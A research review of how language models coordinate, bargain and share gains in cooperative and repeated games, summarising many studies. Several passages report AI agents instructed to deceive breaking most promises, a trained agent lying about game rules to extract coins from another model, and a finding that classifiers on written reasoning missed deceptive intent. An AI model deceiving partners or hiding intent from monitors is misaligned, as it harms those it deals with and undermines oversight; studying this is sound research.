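A weak shared preference is better than none on the matching questions, but it can be much worse than none when the players have a safe alternative, as Hayler and colleagues found with nine cooperative tasks. One was Cat and Dog, the game that Hu and colleagues used to illustrate off-belief learning. Alice can use a free light to tell Bob which animal she sees, or pay 5 to remove the wall between them. Bob then makes a guess worth 10 if right and −10 if wrong.

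In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted in its reasoning that neither meaning of the light had an inherent advantage and that removing the wall guaranteed 5. It then decided that turning the light on usually goes with the first option, the cat, and turned it on. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that an active signal is a warning, so "on" naturally meant "dog". It didn't consider declining to guess, and the pair lost 10.

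If Bob reads Alice's signal correctly with probability p and always guesses, the pair expects 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is more than 5 only if p is above 3/4, so Alice would need to be more than 75% sure that Bob will read her signal correctly. Once Bob has seen the light, he needs to be only more than 52.5% sure of its meaning for guessing to beat the 0.5 he would get for declining.

This explains how models can do well on the matching questions and badly here. With five equally good options, random players match 20% of the time, so a shared leaning that raises the rate to 50% helps a lot. But if the players agree about the light only 50% of the time, the signal is worth 0, and they have given up 5 to use it. The models' shared background has to make them agree often enough for the game being played, and they don't seem to check whether it does.

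Even copies of the same model had trouble. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. When Hayler and colleagues asked each model for Alice's move 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, reliably removed the wall.

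The researchers told the models that their partner was a copy, which might have let them rely on their own idea of what is natural. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, as though it had a private convention for using the light. It had no such convention, though, and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw.

Changing the wording also had large effects, even though the payoffs stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the choice was between a red and a blue light. Translating the game into German made Qwen3-14B more likely to end it immediately for a reward of 1. Translation would also disrupt any convention based on alphabetical order, because the German word for dog, *Hund*, comes before the word for cat, *Katze*, reversing the English order.

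Newer models give mixed results. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it in only 6% to 11% of cases, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. More reasoning helped all three models, but it lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because it gave the smaller model more opportunity to infer a convention that did not exist.

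### When the alphabet works

Different models sometimes find the same convention and then do better than a cautious player could. In the small card game *Tiny Hanabi Fixed*, each player holds a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees that choice before responding. Choosing B guarantees a payoff of 8 if the second player responds sensibly. The players can get 10 if A and C reliably signal which card the first player holds, but the payoffs don't determine which letter goes with which card.

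Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for this game. Programs by different models averaged 9.53 when they played each other, because nearly all of them paired A with 1 and C with 2. Methods that ignore labels would have scored 8. In Cat and Dog, programs by different models averaged −0.51 using the same kind of reasoning. Some matched "on" with "cat" because they treated each as the first item in its pair, while others read off and on as 0 and 1, and so matched "off" with "cat".

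In the original version of Tiny Hanabi, only one convention always earns 10. It pairs A with 2 and C with 1, and a player can work it out from the payoffs alone. The programs averaged only 6.48 because some followed the payoffs and others followed the alphabet. In another test, one lever paid 1.01 and another had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either lever would work if everyone chose it. As Schelling observed, an option with a lower payoff can be focal, but the models also need a shared view of whether labels or payoffs take priority.

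Models that choose each action themselves handle some meaningful clues well. In a game called *Hint-Guess*, one player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a target card in the partner's hand. The obvious hint is a card that looks like the target. A player who has no such card can show one that doesn't resemble any of the partner's other cards either, so the partner can work out the target by elimination. The models used the same strategies as people and did about as well. Programs written by models did poorly, often because they sorted the cards by name or position and ignored resemblance.

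### Written principles and what they give up

The trouble comes from assuming a convention that the partner may not share, so Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers give their agents the same short set of instructions, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. It serves the same purpose as the shared training method in other-play. Their hand-written version tells agents to avoid arbitrary signals and roles.

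With these principles in the prompt, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in Cat and Dog in every pairing. Without them, average scores in the 16 pairings ranged from −1 to 7, though each average covers only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games worked much less reliably.

The principles also have a drawback, which is clearest when two copies of a model play a longer game. In the ten-round version of Cat and Dog below, the players can try out a signal and keep it if it works. A failure is a score below the threshold the researchers set for each task.

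| Task | Model | Average score without → with principles | Failures without → with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, one round | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
| Similar signalling game, ten rounds | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Fragile bridge | Grok 4.1 Fast | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% |
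| | GPT-5.2 | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |

Without the principles, the models built conventions worth up to 100 points in the ten-round game. With the principles, they took the safe 5 points in every round, which avoided all failures but gave up between a third and a half of their points. The principles had the same effect on programs for Tiny Hanabi Fixed, where the average score between different models fell from 9.53 to 7.10. The principles forbid the alphabetical convention because it is arbitrary, even though it works.

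On the fragile bridge, where one agent has to hold back while the other crosses, Grok 4.1 Fast's average score improved with the principles because heavily penalized collapses became rarer. But failures doubled, since the two copies of the model often waited for each other.

Hayler and colleagues also used an automated search to generate principles, which were about a third as long as their own. These principles recommend actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and warn against those that work only if the partner infers one unstated reason. They helped Grok 4.1 Fast more than the hand-written principles did, although the search had used only programs and two of the games. They are also less strict, since they would allow a convention that most partners would recognise. An agent still has to estimate what partners will recognise, which the models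 got wrong in Cat and Dog.

The principles can make agents safer partners. But the players share one reward in all nine tasks, so the experiments don't show how agents using the principles would divide anything between themselves.

### Copies that need to differ

Sinishaw and colleagues tested thirteen models, each of which knew it was playing against a copy of itself. Two were commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, and eleven were open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a model that always chose the first one would not appear to coordinate. Each copy gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used these to calculate the expected payoffs.

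Knowing that the partner is a copy helps when both players should do the same thing. In the stag hunt, for example, a model that hunts stag can expect its copy to do the same. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in that game and in a game about contributing to a shared fund, on the researchers' scale where 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and 1 is the best joint outcome.

The same knowledge is a handicap when players have to choose different actions. In games that reward this, Gemma 3 12B and two other Gemma models scored below −0.5. They would have done better by choosing at random, because both copies of each model tended to favour the same action. The commercial models did much better, so this is not a general limit of language models. Among the open-weight models, size did not predict success.

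The Battle of the Sexes was difficult for some models too. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88. With two actions and payoffs of 3 and 2, that score would mean matching about 6% of the time, compared with 48% in the mixed equilibrium. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in this game and two others, which would mean matching roughly 72% to 79% of the time.

These scores count only the joint payoff, so they don't show which player got more. Each copy has to know which payoffs are its own, so a pair could match every time by following a rule like "Player 1 gets its favourite".

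Copies can take different roles more easily when they have time to react. In the corridor game from Hayler and colleagues, the agents can see each other move. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast got through in every game, and two copies of GPT-5.2 failed in only 2% of games. Programs written by different models failed in 17%.

Sinishaw and colleagues also put the open-weight models into teams of two or three, where each team's result depended on how many members chose each action. With three actions available, most models did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in nearly every game. They left out the two commercial models because of the expense, so it is unclear whether stronger models would have the same difficulty.

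### How much do models ask for?

The *Nash demand game* tests fairness more directly and works like Schelling's puzzle about claiming parts of $100. Two players each demand part of 100 tokens, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 100. Any pair of positive demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, from 99 and 1 to 50 and 50. In Schelling's puzzle, nearly everyone in his sample claimed half.

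Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including this one. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41% on average. The table shows what would happen if two players made such demands, with some other demands for comparison.

| Demands | Left unclaimed | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 36 | 1,024 |
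| 32 and 41 | 27 | 1,312 |
| 41 and 41 | 18 | 1,681 |
| 50 and 50 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 51 and 51 | 100, since both get nothing | 0 |

Two such models would waste between 18 and 36 tokens. If their demands were the same, the result would pass the equal-payoffs test, but both could have had more. If one of them played a partner that demanded 51, the partner would get more than half and the first model would get only what it demanded. That pairing is plausible, because average demands ranged from 32% to 51% across all the models that played each other.

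These combinations are calculated, not observed in games. The newest Claude models in the study played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each. Most of the games, apparently including this one, ran for ten rounds, and the models could see the earlier rounds. Low demands may therefore partly be a response to particular opponents.

They may also reflect caution more than generosity. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes a division, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. Anthropic's models kept 50% to 60% for themselves when proposing. The same models asked for less when both sides had to make demands at once and incompatible demands would leave them with nothing.

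Affonso also reports that models from different companies are very similar at coordination, with scores between 0.62 and 0.85. Each score is how often the players' choices match, averaged over several games, including matching pennies, where a match is a win for one player and a loss for the other. The scores are therefore a rough guide to coordination and do not measure how the gains were shared.

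### Finding an equal division

Agents can use equality as a focal point only if they can find the equal outcome. This is easy when dividing 100 tokens and harder when dividing several objects that people value differently. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide objects fairly among people and compared their answers with those of human volunteers in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe.

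One problem has three objects and 5 units of money to divide among three people.

| Person | Value of object 1 | Value of object 2 | Value of object 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the people get objects 1, 2 and 3 in that order, worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone's total to 45. Of the human volunteers, 55.1% proposed this. GPT-4o did so in 8% of its answers and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

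A preference for a different idea of fairness doesn't explain the models' answers here. The third person values object 1 at 50 and might envy the first person. Giving the third person the money would prevent this, with totals of 45, 40 and 50. That division is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share, but only Gemini 1.5 Pro ever proposed it, in 4% of its answers.

In another problem without money, 32.6% of people chose the only perfectly equal allocation. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did. When Hosseini and Khanna instead gave the models a short list of allocations to choose from, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still hardly ever chose it.

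GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore seem to have recognised an equal division more easily than they could construct one. The models' explanations fit this account. They often handed out objects one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces an equal division. All four models date from 2024, and better arithmetic alone might remove much of the problem in newer ones. The models were also dividing things among other people, with no partner to match and nothing to gain, so the study measures ideas of fairness rather than coordination.

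Even so, the results matter for virtual bargaining, because an agent that would accept an equal division will not choose its part in it if it can't work out what that division is. If a person can work it out and the agent can't, they may fail to match even though they have the same idea of fairness.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compared models with people in strategic games. In bargaining, models generally made more equal offers than people did and rejected fewer unfair ones. In the Battle of the Sexes, a study of repeated play found that models did worse than people. A tendency to offer equal shares helps little in that game, because the players get unequal payoffs whenever their choices match.

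The review gives few effect sizes because many of the abstracts it relies on don't report them. Much of the evidence on bargaining comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A 2024 study it cites, by Kitadai and colleagues, found that models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game, in which the proposer offers almost nothing and the other player accepts. The generous offers of older models may therefore be weak evidence of what a newer model would propose.

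## Language models in repeated games and with messages

Repeated games let players take turns getting the outcome they prefer, and messages let them propose doing so. Games with both can therefore show whether language models use history and messages to share the gains or only to coordinate on the same outcome more often.

### GPT-4 and the partner that took turns

Akata, Schulz and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play the Battle of the Sexes for ten rounds. If both players chose the same option, one scored 10 and the other 7; otherwise, both scored 0. Before each choice, the model read the rules and the results so far. Some of its partners were simple programs, including one that alternated between the two options, as pairs of people often do in this game.

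GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round against the alternating program, so they matched only half the time. Changing the labels, cover stories and payoffs made no difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 as an outside observer, but it did not act on this pattern when choosing its own moves. When they had it predict the program's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate in round 5.

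Akata and colleagues published how often each pair matched and how often the first player chose its favourite. These two rates are enough to estimate each player's points. Perfect turn-taking would give both players 85 points.

| First player | Second player | Matches in 10 rounds | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Alternating program | 5 | 50 | 35 |
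| GPT-4, predicting first | Alternating program | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 6 | 42 | 60 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4 | 9 | 63 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4, predicting first | 10 | 100 | 70 |
| GPT-4, predicting first | GPT-4, predicting first | 10 | 100 | 70 |

The estimates for games with ordinary GPT-4 as the second player assume that it always chose its favourite option, as it did even against a program that never gave way.

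When both copies predicted the other's move before choosing, they matched in every round, but always on the first player's favourite. Even the worse-off copy did better than either ordinary copy, so the result improves the smallest payoff but fails the tests of equal payoffs and equal turns. When only one copy predicted, it accepted the other's favourite in both roles. Prediction made the model easier to coordinate with but also easier to exploit, much like the flexible agents in Stastny and colleagues' work.

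The benefit of prediction also depended on the model's role. As the second player, GPT-4 with prediction matched the alternating program in only three rounds, fewer than it did without prediction. Two alternating programs never matched, because each began with the option that favoured the other player.

In a follow-up experiment, 195 people played ten rounds against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. They believed their partner could be a person or a machine. With the prediction step, pairs matched more often, and people scored about 0.74 points more per round and were more likely to think they had played a human. But these gains don't establish that the pairs took turns, because a stubborn person's score would also rise if the model predicted their choice and gave way.

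### What newer models do

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and most of the evidence on its successors is about coordination. Affonso used the same payoffs in one game, but the published coordination scores combine that game with others.

*VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models from around 2025 that can read images. One of its games, Battle of the Colors, is a visual game similar to the Battle of the Sexes. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best play scores 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 33.8, OpenAI's o3 scored 16.7, and eleven of the models scored below 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, like GPT-4, were better at predicting a partner than at using the prediction. They correctly predicted another player's next action in this game about 60% of the time, compared with 26.5% for random guessing.

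*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that more recent reasoning models cooperated in every round of *Harmony*, a game in which cooperating is the best choice whatever the partner does and mutual cooperation is best for both. Models without extended reasoning often failed to cooperate. With the reasoning models set to minimum effort, the only exception was Claude 4.6, which stopped cooperating in round 5 because its partner had refused four times, even though switching could only lower its own payoff. Harmony has one equilibrium and no conflict over it, so it doesn't test whether these models would share anything.

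*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares agents that predict only their partner's next move with agents that infer the partner's whole strategy and plan ahead. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, agents that only predict the next move eventually settle close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. Agents that plan ahead settle close to an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can include plans whose benefits come only later. Simulations with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight reasoning model, supported this distinction.

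In the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that predicts one move ahead can follow a partner who is already taking turns, but has no reason to give up its favourite to start taking turns itself. This fits how GPT-4 played with the alternating program and with its own copy. Planning further ahead doesn't guarantee a fair result either. The repeated game has an equilibrium in which the first player always gets its favourite and another in which the players strictly alternate, so proving that agents reach an equilibrium doesn't show which one they reach.

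### Switching in step

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could alternate between moves without taking turns with their partners. They tested the models on four games, including Snowdrift.

| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
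| **A insists** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the players take turns insisting, each averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Without messages, two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, switched actions in nearly every round. But among the pairs in which both players alternated perfectly, 88% of the Qwen pairs and 80% of the Granite pairs both gave way in one round and both insisted in the next. These players received equal payoffs but averaged only 1.5 each, half of what they would have earned by taking turns.

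In another version, each player sent one message before every round. The average rate of switching across the four games and six cover stories fell from 64% to 19%. Payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points per player per round, depending on the game, and pairs more often reached the outcome that corresponds to both players giving way in Snowdrift. That outcome passes the test of equal payoffs, but it isn't an equilibrium of a single round, because either player could get 5 by insisting instead. The effect varied between models, and players switched more with messages than without them in five of the 96 comparisons.

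### When talk gets in the way

Messages had the opposite effect in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 1,400 Battle of the Sexes games between copies of GPT-4o or of Llama 4 Maverick. The payoffs were (10,7) and (7,10), games lasted one round or ten, and the instructions were in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. The researchers gave each agent a cooperative or selfish personality, which its partner didn't know. In half the games, the agents exchanged messages before each choice.

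Without messages, GPT-4o pairs almost never matched at first but reached a moderate match rate over ten rounds. With messages, they improved only slightly and matched less often overall. Llama 4 pairs improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them.

Cheap talk theory predicts the reverse. For these payoffs, players match 48% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, and one round of simultaneous announcements raises this to about 71% in Farrell's model. The language models apparently failed to turn their messages into a shared choice.

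Llama 4 pairs did as well or better with messages when the game was in Vietnamese, but often slightly worse with them when it was in English or Arabic, especially in one-round games. The estimates are very uncertain, so this is weak evidence that messages help more in one language than another.

Buscemi and colleagues measured success by adding the two players' rewards. Every match gives a total of 17, whichever player gets the 10, so the results show how well pairs coordinated but not whose favourite won.

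The results may differ from those in Snowdrift because two Snowdrift players can agree that both will give way, which treats them equally, while any single match in the Battle of the Sexes favors one player. However, the two studies used different models, and neither tested this explanation.

The same difference matters in *Chicken*, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course. Its payoffs have the same ranking as Snowdrift's. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, asked copies of Gemma 3 12B to reach one of the two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves. The models exchanged sensible messages but struggled to agree on who would swerve, even with several rounds of talk. Swerving together gives both drivers equal payoffs, but it counts as a failure when the goal is a pure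 equilibrium. So talk can look helpful in Snowdrift and unhelpful in Chicken partly because the researchers set different goals.

Huh and Mohapatra solved the problem by training both the players and a further model that could change the rules of the conversation or add statements to the players' instructions. With the added statements, the players always reached a pure equilibrium, and players from separate training runs could do so with each other. But the same player could still have to swerve every time, since that is one of the two pure equilibria.

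### Using messages to repair cooperation

Talk helps more clearly when both players want to return to an outcome they have already reached together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is an equilibrium, but cooperation can be one too if players expect to meet again. Suppose each player gets 3 per round for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. If each round has a 70% chance of being followed by another, permanent cooperation has an expected total payoff of 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10. Defecting now, followed by mutual defection in every later round, has an expected total payoff of 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 7.3.

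In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Gemma 3 12B these payoffs and this chance of continuing, then ran every game for 30 rounds. Each choice had a 10% chance of flipping by accident, so a player couldn't tell whether a partner had meant to defect.

In one game without messages, a player defected in round 6 to test its partner. The players then copied each other's moves, but one returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both defected in rounds 16 and 17, but one wrote "I hope we can both cooperate moving forward". They cooperated again in round 18 and in most rounds after that.

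On average, players whose instructions gave them no motive beyond their own payoff also returned to cooperation after a mutual defection more often with messages (22% of the time) than without them (9%). *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) also found high cooperation, 89% to 95% through round 15, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with messages where players didn't know how long the game would last. Mutual cooperation gives both players equal payoffs here, so the pairs didn't have to decide whose preferred outcome to restore.

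The repair works only if the messages are honest. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive, and these broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the two-player game, the partner could respond by defecting, but the four-player game offered less protection. Agents there chose between harvesting a shared resource and cleaning up so that it could keep producing, and cleaners couldn't exclude a deceiver from the harvest. When one deceiver played with three agents instructed to be benevolent, messages raised the group's total payoff from 10.18 to 11.27 per round, but only the deceiver gained. Its payoff rose from 3.76 to 7.13, while that of each other agent fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

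### Does reasoning about fairness cause fair choices?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose, and this reasoning seems to show their motives directly. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used it to argue that fairness is central to how models cooperate.

In one repeated game, two Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each agent's share is proportional to its bid, and each pays what it bids. If both bid 0.5, each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.5, and neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, they get the same shares but a profit of 0.9 each. Over the rounds, the agents lowered their bids and approached the outcome with the highest total profit.

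In one round, an agent bid 0.1 against its partner's 0.2 and earned a profit of 0.57, while the partner earned 1.13. The agent decided to stay at 0.1 to encourage the partner to match it and "equalize our profits". This wording suggests a concern for fairness, though the agent also noted that it was already earning more than it had at the start. The agents had been told in their prompt that they would all benefit from lowering their bids together, and that they should match a cooperative partner and punish an exploitative one. In its reasoning, the agent referred to this advice by its heading in the prompt.

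The agents' behaviour near the end of the other game also suggests self-interest. In that game, two firms choose how much to produce, and both earn more if both limit their output. The agents learned to do this, but one began to produce more in the second-to-last round, and in the final round an agent chose the most profitable reply. An agent that valued equal profits for their own sake would have no reason to stop limiting its output when the game was about to end. Yao and colleagues also found that agents gave up on matching each other when their valuations were far apart.

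Yao and colleagues describe each agent with a formula that starts with its own profit and adds its partner's profit and a penalty for unequal actions. They estimated the weights from the agents' choices and reasoning. But a selfish agent that fears retaliation could make the same choices, so a good fit doesn't establish that the agent cares about its partner. Yao and colleagues didn't run a causal test, such as removing or rewriting the passages about fairness before the model chooses, or using a game in which the fair choice brings no later reward.

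Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of deceptive agents' private reasoning. It did no better than chance at identifying which agents that promised to cooperate actually intended to. A classifier that used the model's internal activations separated the two cases perfectly, though only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the comparison came from agents that had intended to cooperate. This result is a further reason for caution, because in that experiment the activations contained information about the coming choice that the written reasoning left out.

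### Training models to split

The obvious way to make agents share reliably is to train them on the outcomes. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) examined the effects of such training. In one of its games, *Trust-and-Split*, two players repeatedly divide ten coins. In each round, each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands determine which player values each coin at 10 and which at 1. Players see only their own hand, exchange messages, and then claim coins. If the claims total more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

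If both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. If the player who values the coins more takes them all, the payoffs are 100 and 0, for an average of 50. Both players are equally likely to have the higher value, so the second arrangement resembles taking turns. Each round is very unequal, but both players get more over time.

The first experiments used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded each agent for its own payoff. Models from several families all became greedy in this game and two others. In Trust-and-Split, the agents still told each other their hands honestly, but then each claimed every coin. Their messages gave them the information they needed to share the coins, but they had no incentive to do so.

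Rewarding agents for the sum of both payoffs produced nearly perfect cooperation between copies. It also produced agents that a greedy partner could easily exploit. The alternative method, *Advantage Alignment*, trains an agent to make its generosity depend on how well it has been doing. In reinforcement learning, an action's *advantage* is how much better its result is than the agent would normally expect. Ordinary training strengthens the agent's action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A¹ₜ. Advantage Alignment adds another term:

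A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ

Here A²ₜ is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and γ gives less weight to results further in the past. The sum measures how well recent rounds have gone for the agent. Training strengthens actions that help the partner when the sum is positive and discourages them when it is negative. With β set to 0, every run became greedy.

The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for agents built on Qwen 2.5 7B.

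| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum | Trained on the sum | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment recovered much of the gain from sharing and protected themselves from greedy partners, but they exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally. The gap was wider in a similar splitting game without messages, at 134 to 103. The method teaches agents to share with partners who can retaliate, and it gives less protection to those who cooperate regardless.

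The training was also unreliable, since two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents. The researchers paired Advantage Alignment agents with copies from the same run, so it isn't clear whether agents from separate runs would share as well. Training another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed in all three runs.

Larger models without this training were vulnerable to exploitation. An agent trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort learned to misstate the rules, for example by insisting that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted this and gave up coins. An agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because exploitation no longer earned it more.

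### Open bargaining as a comparison

If agents that can't communicate choose by virtual bargaining, they should make the choices they would agree to if they could bargain openly. Research on open bargaining can show what those agreements look like. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and programs designed to maximise their own expected gains. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Players could propose, accept or reject trades but couldn't otherwise communicate, and people never bargained with machines.

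In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and others often rejected their offers. But the agents often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and their partners usually accepted.

Trading equal numbers of chips doesn't guarantee equal gains. Suppose a seller values a blue chip at $0.20, a buyer values it at $0.90, and both value a green chip at $0.50. If they swap one for one, the seller gains $0.30 and the buyer gains $0.40. One-for-one trading is easy to recognise and looks fair, much like Schelling's equal splits, but it only roughly equalises payoffs. The models' generosity may also work only among themselves, because a person who learned that they concede easily could demand more.

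No study seems to have directly tested the prediction that language models' silent choices match the agreements they reach when they can talk. Qian and colleagues mention virtual bargaining but did not have the same agents play a silent version. Buscemi and colleagues, and Lorè and colleagues, compared silent games with games that allowed messages, but they didn't check for this match. The nearest evidence about people is mixed. In Isoni and colleagues' work with the bargaining table, the position of the discs strongly guided silent players but mattered less when players could negotiate.

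A test could use the earlier choice between (10,1) and (5,5), with one group of agents negotiating openly and a second group of the same agents choosing without communicating. If a mismatch gives both players nothing, the Nash product is higher for (5,5), which is also the outcome that a simple preference for equality would select. Raising only the first player's mismatch payoff to 4, as in the earlier example, would make the Nash product higher for (10,1), while a preference for equality would still select (5,5). If both the open agreements and the silent choices then moved to (10,1), this would support virtual bargaining over a general habit of splitting equally.

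## Populations of agents: are their conventions fair or arbitrary?

Two agents that keep meeting can settle on their own arrangement, such as taking turns. In a large population, an agent mostly meets strangers and has to guess what they will do from how earlier strangers behaved. A convention can then spread without anyone choosing it. Economists have used simple simulated agents to study whether such conventions divide the gains equally. Experiments with populations of language models are newer, and most use games in which all conventions have the same payoffs.

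### Dividing property with strangers

Building on a model that Young published in 1993, Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000) simulated a population whose members repeatedly divide property, in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*. In each meeting, two randomly chosen agents play a version of the Nash demand game. Each agent demands 30%, 50% or 70% of the property, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than the total.

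| | B demands 70 | B demands 50 | B demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A demands 70** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 70, 30 |
| **A demands 50** | 0, 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 30 |
| **A demands 30** | 30, 70 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

The game has three equilibria in pure strategies: (70,30), (50,50) and (30,70). None of them wastes anything, so they differ only in who gains.

Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and expects the next opponent to behave like them. It usually makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability it picks a demand at random. Suppose a fraction h of the opponents it remembers demanded 70 and a fraction l demanded 30. The agent's expected payoffs are then:

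- 30 from demanding 30, whatever the opponent does
- 50(1 − h) from demanding 50
- 70l from demanding 70

These payoffs explain why a custom sustains itself. If everyone remembers only demands for 50, demanding 50 again earns 50, demanding 70 earns nothing, and demanding 30 earns only 30. Everyone therefore demands 50, so their opponents continue to remember only demands for 50.

An unequal custom works the same way if the agents can tell who is expected to demand more. Suppose members of one group have always demanded 70 from members of another, who have always demanded 30. An agent in the first group would get less by making any other demand, and an agent in the second would get nothing by asking for more. Both therefore have a reason to continue, even if neither believes that the division is deserved.

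### Why equal splits last longer

The occasional random demands can eventually overturn either custom, but overturning the equal one takes more of them. If a share h of the opponents an agent remembers demanded 70, it expects to earn 50(1 − h) by demanding 50. An agent used to equal splits switches to demanding 30 when that amount falls below 30, which requires h to exceed 40%. Any other way of overturning the equal custom takes even more random demands.

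Under the unequal custom, an agent used to getting 70 switches to demanding 50 when 70(1 − x) falls below 50, where x is the fraction of remembered opponents who demanded 50 instead of 30. This happens when x is above 2/7, or about 29%. With a memory of ten meetings, three unexpected demands are enough to make this agent switch, while an agent used to equal splits needs five.

The formal result supports the same conclusion. If memories are long, the population is large compared with the memory length, and random demands are rare, the population will be at or near equal splits almost all the time in the very long run. Game theorists call such a state *stochastically stable*.

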